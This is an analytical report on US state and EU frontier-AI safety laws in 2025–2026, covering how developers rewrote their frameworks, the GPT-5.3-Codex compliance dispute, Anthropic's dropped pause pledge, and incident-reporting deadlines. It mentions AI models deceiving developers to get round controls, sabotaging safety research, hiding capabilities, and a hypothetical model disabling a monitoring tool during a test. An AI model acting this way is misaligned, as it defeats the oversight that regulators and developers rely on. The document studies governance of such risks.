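New York's office still lacks a bank supervisor's ordinary powers. The act does not let it examine a developer's premises, interview its testers or test its models. DIGIT reviews what companies send it and may pass reports to other government bodies, but only the attorney general can sue a developer for violating its framework. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential reports between states. That would help Illinois and California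 compare what a company told each of them, but it would not let any state verify those reports.

### Preparations up to December 2026

In September 2026 Hochul named Marc Gilman deputy director for the RAISE Act. He was DIGIT's first full-time hire, according to local radio station WRFA's report *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DFS staff with technology and cybersecurity expertise were already working on the law, and the state promised more full-time staff in the following months.

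A registration portal opened in November, and DFS told large developers to register by 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that officials would not say how they would act against a company that failed to do so. DFS guidance sets the filing date for internal-use summaries at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. This filing rule does not specify how thorough a frontier-risk unit's assessments should be.

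Alongside the portal, Hochul opened the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. It will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute and can use the state's computing cluster, but that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. The centre can test a publicly available model and compare the results with the company's claims, but it has no right to see unreleased models or versions without safeguards, on which a frontier-risk unit does its most important tests.

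Enforcement staffing came last. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit called AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency to lead enforcement of the act. Ten days later, her office was still looking for lawyers to staff it, according to The Legal 500.

National Law Review advises companies to assign registration to legal, corporate governance and finance staff, but to involve model safety staff in the framework and in incident reporting. It also recommends giving every commitment in the framework an owner and keeping evidence of how test results affected decisions. This suggests that most of the work New York adds can go to staff who don't work on models. The need to keep evidence does affect testers, though, and under Illinois's law auditors will review that evidence.

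### Illinois brings in auditors

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its requirements resemble California's, but it also requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of whether developers comply with their safety obligations. California and New York both considered audits and dropped them, so Illinois is the only one of the three states to require them.

The audits partly fill the gap in assurance that the Future of Life Institute found in all five published frameworks in 2025.

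An auditor's needs are easiest to see with a single promise. Take again the sentence in which a developer undertakes to have an outside evaluator test each model for help with biological weapons before release. To confirm that the company kept it, an auditor would want:

- the version of the framework in force on the release date, with any later changes;
- the evaluator's contract and full report, with dates;
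- a record of which version of the model the evaluator tested, and whether it still had its safeguards;
- enough of the raw results to see that the test took place as described;
- a note of who approved the release, when they did so, and what they had read.

Lawyers can find the evaluator's contract, but only the frontier-risk unit can explain whether the model tested was close enough to the one released. Developers often keep training a model after the first tests, as Anthropic did with several snapshots of Claude Opus 4, so an auditor will need testers who can account for the differences. Signatories of the EU Code already have to track key decisions and be able to justify their methods, so they should already have much of the evidence Illinois requires. A developer that has not signed, such as Meta, may have more of it to produce.

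New York's abandoned audit clause suggests what a full audit report might cover. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material, assessed the developer's steps to comply, listed any failures, and examined its internal controls. The lead auditor would have signed the report, and the developer would have published a redacted copy. Such an audit gives a frontier-risk unit some protection, because executives who ignored the unit's findings would risk having an outside auditor record it.

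But a compliance audit can be only as strict as the framework it checks, and the prospect of an audit gives lawyers another reason to prefer vague promises. The same early print of New York's bill addressed this by requiring developers to write protocols specific enough for an outsider to tell whether they had followed them, but legislators cut that clause too. Auditors who are skilled enough to recognise evasive commitments and independent enough to point them out could still press companies for clearer ones. California's laws on auditors and verifiers took up the questions of skill and independence that autumn.

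### The dispute over federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws in areas it has the power to regulate. Republicans tried in 2025 to impose a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strike it from a budget bill. In January, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to AI development. The law firm Alston & Bird counts the RAISE Act as the second major state AI law since that order, after SB 53.

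On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order also threatened some states' federal broadband money and called for a single national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, not just an executive order.

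Supporters of preemption argue that a model is a national product and that companies should not have to satisfy fifty legislatures. New York's law, for example, applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, wherever its developer is based. States answer that they regulate many products sold to their residents, and that Congress has put nothing in place of the laws it would remove. Hochul made this case in September 2026, saying that leaders who do not take AI regulation seriously are abdicating their responsibility.

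The March 2026 amendment copied California's definitions, which weakened the complaint that state laws form a patchwork. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says the three states' laws formed a de facto national standard by November. The Paypers emphasised the remaining differences, such as New York's shorter reporting deadline and Illinois's audits. A company can handle those differences by meeting the strictest rule everywhere, which costs little for a deadline but considerably more for an audit.

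Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as New York's. A developer that chooses to follow it satisfies the state's reporting duty but must still send New York copies. The Act has no such arrangement for frameworks, disclosure statements or fees, so a federal law would have to preempt those requirements to remove them.

No federal statute had preempted the state laws by late November 2026. Crowell & Moring noted that the new congressional majorities were promising federal AI legislation. Congress could set a minimum and let states go further, or it could bar them from imposing stricter rules. If it used SB 53 as the limit, as Americans for Responsible Innovation had feared in 2025, California's requirements would survive in substance, but New York's office and Illinois's audits might not.

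The effect on a company's hiring depends on the task. The table is based on the worst outcome for the states, in which Congress overrides all three laws without replacing them.

| Work | Which rules require it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models against thresholds | EU Code; frameworks under all three state laws | The Code's duty, for models on the EU market |
| Publishing the full framework | All three state laws | A voluntary practice; the Code requires at most a public summary |
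| Reporting incidents to an authority | EU AI Act; all three state laws | Reports to the AI Office |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | California and New York | No regular summaries; the Code still covers internal use in its risk rules |
| Registration, ownership lists and fees | New York | Nothing |
| Independent compliance audit | Illinois | Nothing equivalent; the Code requires outside testing of models |

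A company that expects Congress to preempt the state laws therefore has little reason to cut its testers, because European law will require their work anyway. It has good reason to use outside lawyers rather than permanent staff for the state filings until Congress decides. The uncertainty should favour technical over administrative hiring, at least among developers that sell in Europe. Developers might also postpone both kinds of hiring, especially since New York's maximum penalty for a first violation may be lower than the yearly cost of a small compliance team.

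Putting off preparation is riskier for the audits than for registration. The Illinois framework duties begin in January 2027 and the audits in January 2028, so the first auditors will probably ask about decisions companies made in 2027. A developer can register late and pay the fine, but if nobody recorded why it judged a model safe to release, it cannot reliably reconstruct the reasons a year later.

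## What developers changed in their documents and staffing by mid-2026

By the summer of 2026, four of the largest developers had rewritten or replaced their published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI said they did so to meet legal requirements, while Google gave no legal reason. There is much less evidence about whom these companies hired or moved, so the documents are the best guide to how regulation affected frontier-risk units.

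### Compliance frameworks and rewritten policies

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. The company was the first major AI developer to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It has tiers for judging what a model can do in each area, and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents.

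Anthropic described much of this as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. One addition was cyber offence, for which its May 2025 policy had no threshold. The law may well explain this, because Anthropic had signed the Code, which requires tiers for that risk. But models had also become much better at hacking, and Anthropic did not say which reason mattered more.

OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how its practices fit "emerging legal requirements" and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of a fuller framework under the EU Code. It adopts California's definition of catastrophe, which has far lower thresholds than the Preparedness Framework's.

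The new document also brings back harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had stopped treating as a critical risk in April 2025. In a very short section, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no tiers, and argues that monitoring after release addresses influence operations better than testing beforehand. Since the Code requires measurable tiers for this risk, OpenAI needs either to have set them in the fuller framework or to persuade the AI Office that they are unnecessary.

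xAI changed its text twice. In August 2025, xAI (2025) was using its own definition of a catastrophe, with a limit of more than 100 deaths or over 1 billion dollars in damage. In a version dated 30 December, xAI (2025) quoted California's definition in full and stated that the framework complied with SB 53. That version set two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- it had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test;
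- it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a published benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

The MASK limit was lax, but outsiders could have checked it.

Six months later xAI (2026) rewrote the framework using the EU Code's terms, citing the Code as their source in footnotes. The new version covers harmful manipulation, commits xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year, and allows xAI to proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. xAI removed the statement that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks shown by a benchmark, along with the two numerical conditions and the names of the benchmarks. xAI refers to risk tiers but does not publish them.

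Google kept a single document, its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 2.0 was in force when the Code appeared. Version 3.0 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025) followed in September, and version 3.1 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026) came out on 17 April. Neither the overview nor the list of changes in version 3.1 mentions a law, but several changes resemble the Code's requirements. Google raised its security standard for dangerous models to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It added a lower set of thresholds for "significant" harm, the word the AI Act uses in defining systemic risk. It also now checks at least once a year whether it has followed the framework.

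A GovAI staff member wrote in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the new version's clearer description of the process made it easier to see how Google meets some of its regulatory obligations, and that it was the only version Google had released without a press release. Version 3.1 also lets Google consider what rival models can already do when it judges a risk. The AI Office restricted this kind of clause three months later.

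For Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the evidence covers only the voluntary period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists a framework for each of them, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that had published such policies. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework* (2025) dates version 1.1 of Meta's document to 3 February 2025, although the Future of Life Institute listed the same version under July. These records do not establish whether SB 53 or the Code changed anything at the three companies. The documents' titles don't establish this either, because Microsoft's voluntary policy is also called the Frontier Governance Framework.

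| Company | Earlier framework | Later document | Legal basis named | Accountable person or body, and reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements" | None named in the announcement |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | SB 53 and the EU Code | Legal function runs updates; material ones go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland |
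| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | None in the overview or list of changes | No officer named; "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 December 2025 | SB 53 | "Risk owners", with no named body above them |
| xAI | Version of 30 December 2025 | Version of 30 June 2026 | Code cited as the source of terms | "Risk owners", with legal and compliance reviews |

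### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's duty to comply drew its first public accusation of a breach within six weeks of taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53.

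GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The framework required safeguards for a High model against the risk that the model itself might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

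OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It argued that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". According to its system card, the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

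Nolan reports two objections to this reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous and thought OpenAI was trying not to admit that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

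The second objection is that OpenAI handled uncertainty inconsistently. It was unsure whether the model had reached the cyber threshold, so it assumed the model had. It was also unsure how to measure autonomy, but it accepted indirect evidence that the model fell short. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber, it would have applied the safeguards under its own reading of the framework.

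In court, the attorney general would have to show that the promise applied to this model. Most of the argument would be about what one passage meant, and a judge could consider its wording, OpenAI's past practice and the explanation in the system card. Good faith would help OpenAI only against a charge of misleading the public, because the act makes no such exception for other violations.

OpenAI could easily have avoided the problem by clarifying the passage before the release and publishing its reasons, which SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

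The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No one with legal authority has publicly endorsed either reading of the passage, so the allegation remains unproven. The Midas Project needed only published documents to make its case, which shows that disclosure can work as intended under SB 53.

The case also creates a bad incentive by giving lawyers a reason to advise against precautionary classifications. OpenAI exposed itself to the accusation by classifying the model as High before it had proof. A company that waited for proof would have owed no extra safeguards and faced no complaint. OpenAI still defends precautionary classifications in its later compliance framework, where it says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

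### Why a company would keep two documents

The Midas Project based its accusation on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, before OpenAI had published a separate compliance framework. In the statements Nolan reports, OpenAI disputed what the passage meant but did not deny that SB 53 made it enforceable. Since May 2026, OpenAI has designated another document as its SB 53 framework. That document describes the tiers and gives examples, but attaches no specific safeguards to them. Instead, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. A breach of that promise would be much harder to prove than a breach of a rule that a High model needs certain safeguards.

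OpenAI has not linked the new document to the dispute, and there are more ordinary reasons to have two separate texts. The company says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on the computing thresholds in legislation. A single text would have to switch between definitions or stretch OpenAI's own to fit California's.

A separate voluntary policy also gives a company room to experiment. The law firm Davis Polk warned that SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework adds compliance risk. A frontier-risk unit that wants to try a new kind of test might therefore put it in the voluntary policy, where the company can drop it if it does not work. METR, which is outside the industry, made the same distinction when it warned that its template for the Code did not represent what it would recommend without regulation.

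With separate policies, readers have to work out which promise counts, and staff have to judge the same test results against two sets of thresholds. The GovAI staff member who reviewed Google's framework considered the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomed Google's decision to keep a single document. That decision also shows that the law does not require companies to split their policies. But if Google counts as a large frontier developer, any promise about catastrophic risk in the document could become grounds for a penalty.

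A voluntary policy can still matter legally when a developer keeps it separate from its statutory framework. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework, in the text reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". This definition depends on a document's contents, not its title, and the main voluntary policies plausibly fit it. OpenAI's own text would give a prosecutor some support, since it states that the two frameworks together describe the company's practices and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases.

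The company has a good answer. SB 53 requires it to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", in the singular, and the company has publicly said which document that is. Fining it for missing a more ambitious voluntary goal would also discourage companies from setting such goals. A court might well accept these arguments, but no ruling has settled the question.

A prosecutor could still use the voluntary policy through SB 53's ban on misleading statements. If Anthropic told the public that it was following a safeguard in its Responsible Scaling Policy when it knew it had stopped, the attorney general could sue over the false statement without proving that the policy was a legal framework. If Anthropic announced that it had dropped the safeguard, it would not have made a false statement. A prosecutor would therefore probably begin with the compliance framework and use the voluntary policy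 mainly as evidence that the company misled people.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic openly dropped a major commitment two months after it separated its documents. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, describes it as the policy's most significant update so far. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that the company had dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

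Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the protections for the most capable models are now recommendations for the industry. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments" and will grade its own progress toward them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and Anthropic's safeguards fit together. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a Risk Report with little or nothing redacted.

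In May 2025, the Frontier Red Team's inability to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold was enough to trigger a fixed set of protections. The unit now has more to write, and for the higher levels its findings feed into an argument about overall risk, which executives can weigh against other considerations.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

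Anthropic also gave a political reason, saying it had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it doubted that one company could meet the higher requirements alone. For example, it cited a report in which RAND judged that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

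The rival explanation is that binding frameworks discourage ambitious promises. SB 53 took effect eight weeks before the rewrite, and a careful lawyer would advise removing a pledge to pause from any document a court might read. The new roadmap fits this advice well, because Anthropic can miss its goals without breaking a commitment.

Three facts count against regulation as the main reason Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. Anthropic had already moved its legal duties into a separate document and declared the scaling policy voluntary, which should have made the pledge safer to keep. It had also been loosening the policy since October 2024, before any law attached penalties to it. And Anthropic itself complained of too little regulation. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code require developers to have frameworks, but none of them forces a competitor to pause because Anthropic has paused.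 A company could make a stricter promise if it expected the law to bind its competitors too.

Anthropic's account is self-interested, and the company dropped the pledge just as keeping it might have become burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi concluded that the company was replacing hard commitments with arguments it found reasonable, and that it had changed its requirements before when they were inconvenient.

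Other critics felt misled. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, conceded that people could easily have believed Anthropic had made a commitment it could not back out of, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the commitment was binding, and had urged him to hold the company to it. If he is right, Anthropic withdrew a promise that some people had relied on, even if its reasons were sound.

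The most convincing explanation for the change is competition and the difficulty of the higher safety levels. Fear of liability may have influenced the wording, since a prosecutor could still try to treat the voluntary policy as a framework. In December, Anthropic had praised SB 53 because it would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. The law did not stop Anthropic from abandoning this one, because the company did so publicly and the pledge was in a document it had placed outside the law's scope.

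Google's experience also weakens the claim that binding frameworks discourage ambition. Google kept one framework, which SB 53 may make enforceable as a whole, and still raised its security standard and added thresholds. xAI's removal of its numerical limits is better evidence for the claim. In January 2026, xAI could have been penalized for failing to meet its 1-in-20 limit on restricted questions, but by July its published framework had no such number to enforce. However, xAI gave no reason for the change, and it may have decided that its benchmarks were out of date.

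### Who writes, reviews and approves

OpenAI's compliance framework has the clearest account of how work is divided between technical and legal staff. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Preparedness and Safety Systems, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and other executives can propose changes to the framework. The legal function runs the process for making changes and determines which ones are necessary to keep the document adequate. It also decides which developments, such as new law or more capable models, the yearly review should consider.

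The frontier-risk unit can therefore suggest new thresholds for the compliance framework, but lawyers manage the document. This supports the claim that regulation has made such work more legal in character, but it does not show that lawyers control releases. OpenAI still bases its justification for accepting a risk partly on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and refers to the Preparedness Framework for how it makes the final decision.

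The EU has also changed who receives some information. OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its most capable models in the EU and makes that company's board responsible for overseeing systemic risk under the Code. Its American company, OpenAI OpCo, is responsible for complying with SB 53. The Irish board and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board both receive material updates to the framework. This satisfies the Code's call for board-level oversight, at least on paper. The arrangement would be more persuasive if OpenAI explained what the Irish directors can do when the parent company wants to release a model they consider too dangerous.

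xAI moved some checking from risk staff to lawyers. In December 2025, its "risk owners" had to reduce the risks assigned to them and also carry out periodic audits of whether the company was following its framework. That arrangement let people check their own work. In the version of June 2026 the audits are no longer among their duties, and "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" check that risk staff follow the framework. The separation is an improvement, but xAI's paragraph on these reviews is nearly word for word the same as OpenAI's from a month earlier. Shared wording suggests that companies are converging on standard legal text, and it reveals little about what xAI's staff actually do.

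Google's new governance section likewise mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating disagreements, but names no officer or council. The GovAI staff member called the section thin because it does not explain who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Earlier versions had assigned some decisions to internal councils.

There is very little evidence about new posts, and the best example predates the laws. According to AI Productivity, a small news site, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, in 2024, and the company was recruiting a Head of Responsible Scaling. So Anthropic was building a dedicated staff for its framework at least a year before SB 53. Kaplan's appointment would fit poorly with the EU Code's presumed structure, because a chief science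 officer may well run research.

OpenAI's list of officers shows which roles existed in May 2026 but not which of them the law created. To show that regulation enlarged or shrank a frontier-risk unit, a company would have to publish its headcount, testing budget or dated changes in who reports to whom. OpenAI, Google and xAI describe functions in their frameworks but give no staff numbers.

### How far the laws caused the changes

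The table labels the evidence for each change "stated" if the company itself attributes the change to a law, and "inferred" if only the wording or timing suggests a link to one.

| Change | Evidence of a legal cause | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compliance framework | Stated | None for the document; much of its content is older |
| Anthropic's removal of the pause pledge | Absent from its reasons; weakly inferred from timing | Competition, unclear thresholds and the cost of acting alone |
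| OpenAI's compliance framework | Stated | The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute may have affected its timing and wording |
| OpenAI Ireland's role in risk oversight | Stated | None |
| xAI's switch to a limit of 50 deaths | Stated | None |
| xAI's removal of numerical limits | Inferred from timing | Outdated benchmarks |
| Google's security standard and governance section | Inferred from wording | Regular revision of its framework |
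| Changes at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | Absent | Not applicable |
| Creation of new posts in frontier-risk units | Absent | Growth of the companies and of their models' abilities |

Timing is the weakest basis for these judgments because developers were already frequently revising their frameworks before the law required anything. Google released its four versions seven to nine months apart, so version 3.1 came at the usual interval. Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its policy less than six weeks after version 3.0. OpenAI published its framework in May and xAI in June, before the start of EU enforcement in August, but neither company mentioned that date.

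Similar wording in the laws and the companies' documents is better evidence of the laws' influence, but the laws borrowed from the companies first. Anthropic claims that its policy informed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also notes that legislation now draws on such documents. A developer whose framework has capability thresholds and a yearly review may therefore be continuing an industry practice that legislators copied. OpenAI credits international standards and METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies as well as the laws.

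The law's influence is clearest where a company adopted something it had previously rejected or would have had little reason to adopt on its own. OpenAI restored manipulation to the risks its framework tracks after deliberately removing it, and xAI lowered the limit of 100 deaths it had chosen. Without the AI Act, OpenAI would have had little reason to give an Irish subsidiary's board oversight of systemic risk. The first two changes brought more harms within the companies' published frameworks, but OpenAI still has no public tiers for manipulation, and xAI's lower limit does not show that it ran more tests.

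## Detecting and escalating incidents within the legal deadlines

Many of the changes companies made to their frameworks described work that frontier-risk units already did. Reporting incidents to an authority was new to the units, and the deadlines are days or hours. To meet them, a company needs staff who notice the event, know which legal definitions to check it against, and can reach someone authorized to file, including at night and on weekends.

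### What each regime counts as an incident

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act's *Recital 115* mentions incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use, so a company cannot ignore an incident because the model was still unreleased.

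The Act does not define "undue delay" in days. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on incident reporting, but it covers only high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment, and not the Article 55 duty. Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for signatories. On 4 November 2025 the Commission also published a template for their reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

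The table compares Commitment 9, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, with SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, and with the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act.

| | The Code | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories, for models with systemic risk | Every frontier developer, large or not | Every frontier developer, large or not |
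| To whom | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Cal OES | DIGIT, the office within DFS |
| What counts | Events in which the model had a direct or indirect part: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of fundamental-rights law | Access to, tampering with or theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury; loss of control that causes death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Same as California |
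| What starts the clock | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough facts for a reasonable belief that it has |
| First report | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the other harms | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as California |
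| Later reports | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional amendment | Optional amendment |
| Incident records | Keep for at least five years | No specific period | No specific period |

The Code's deadlines are presumably in calendar days, because the Code specifies "business days" where they apply. A signatory may miss a deadline only in exceptional circumstances. In both states, only large developers face a penalty for failing to report.

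The main difference is that the Code requires developers to report a serious security breach even if no one is hurt, while the state laws usually require a report only after an injury. The one clear exception in the state laws is when a model deceives its developer. The states' injury threshold can still be lower than the Code's, because any bodily injury is reportable if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control, while under the Code the harm to health must be serious.

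### Awareness, discovery and reasonable belief

How each law defines the start of its deadline matters as much as the number of days it allows, because an investigation can take weeks and the company controls its pace.

Under the Code, the clock starts when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. If saboteurs damage an electricity grid in January and the developer learns in March that its model wrote their code, the two days begin in March. The duty also applies without proof, if the company suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". The drafting is awkward because the clock starts at awareness, but a company can suspect its model's involvement without being sure of it. The safer reading is that the clock starts at reasonable suspicion.

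SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but doesn't define "discovering". A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company could therefore argue that it hasn't discovered the incident until it confirms the theft, the injury and the connection between them. That reading would let it investigate before the 15 days start.

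New York's law makes this harder. Its 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The law does not specify which trigger prevails, but it must be the earlier one, because otherwise the reference to reasonable belief would have no effect. Once its staff have the facts, a company therefore gains no time by postponing the meeting at which executives make the determination.

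In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck interprets the reasonable-belief standard as requiring action even without confirmed harm. A company must indeed report an injury that it reasonably believes occurred, even if it hasn't confirmed it. But for most kinds of incident, the company must believe that someone has already been harmed, not just that someone might be harmed later.

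Financial regulators have faced the same problem. DFS's cybersecurity rules also give banks and insurers 72 hours from determining that a reportable incident has occurred. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents within four business days of judging them material, and to make that judgment without unreasonable delay. New York's reasonable-belief trigger has a similar purpose.

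These differences affect how a company designs its triage, the first sorting of incoming reports. If only California's rule applied, the company could make one legal decision at the end of its investigation and count the deadline from there. Under New York's rule, it needs someone near the start who can recognise when the facts already support a reasonable belief. None of the three texts specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. The deadline could run from when an engineer sees a strange network log or from when a lawyer reads about it two days later, so a cautious company would use the earlier time.

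It would also record several times for each event. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form for a different set of companies, has separate fields for the dates when the incident occurred, when it was detected and when the company became aware that it was reportable. A frontier developer could use the same fields and add the time when someone first connected the event to its model.

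### From a first signal to a filed report

Measure 9.1 of the Code requires signatories to look for incidents outside their own systems, in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also help users, companies that build on the model and other outsiders report incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels. Signatories need only consider the Code's other methods, which include paying outsiders who find flaws, monitoring known malware for signs of the model's use, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy.

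Some signals will come from staff. The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires large developers to run is badly suited to urgent reports, because it works on monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. An engineer who sees weights leaving the network needs to reach someone by phone immediately. A developer may also first hear of an incident from a regulator, since both states let members of the public file reports. Cal OES had no reporting system ready in early 2026 but now has a confidential portal for developers and the public, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

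Security teams at banks and technology companies commonly have a triage desk, though no legal text requires one. The person on duty separates ordinary misuse from events that may involve the company's model and a serious harm, and records when each fact arrived. Vivek Mohan, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn, told Cybersecurity Law Report that internal escalation pathways should be a "day one" obligation and should reach managers senior enough for timely reporting.

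The Code and the state laws define incidents differently, so a lawyer has to classify each event under both, with help from a member of the frontier-risk unit on several questions. Suppose a model disables a monitoring tool during a hacking test. Under the state laws, the company must decide whether the model was deceiving its developer, whether the test was "designed to elicit this behavior", and whether the episode shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A tester who knows why the company ran the test and what the model had done before can answer these questions, but a lawyer reading a summary probably cannot.

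Companies should also record why they decided an event was not reportable. The Code's duty to keep track of key decisions in risk assessment arguably covers this. In New York, such a record would be the company's best evidence that it did not yet have a reasonable belief.

The company then needs someone who can decide to file a report, and a deputy for nights and holidays. Under the Code's presumed structure, the executives who run research and products manage the response to serious incidents, but Commitment 9 does not specify who decides whether to report them. Those executives may have the most to lose from a report about their own model, so it would be sensible to let the risk executive or general counsel file without their consent. The three contacts that large developers must register in New York could also make this decision, though the law does not require it.

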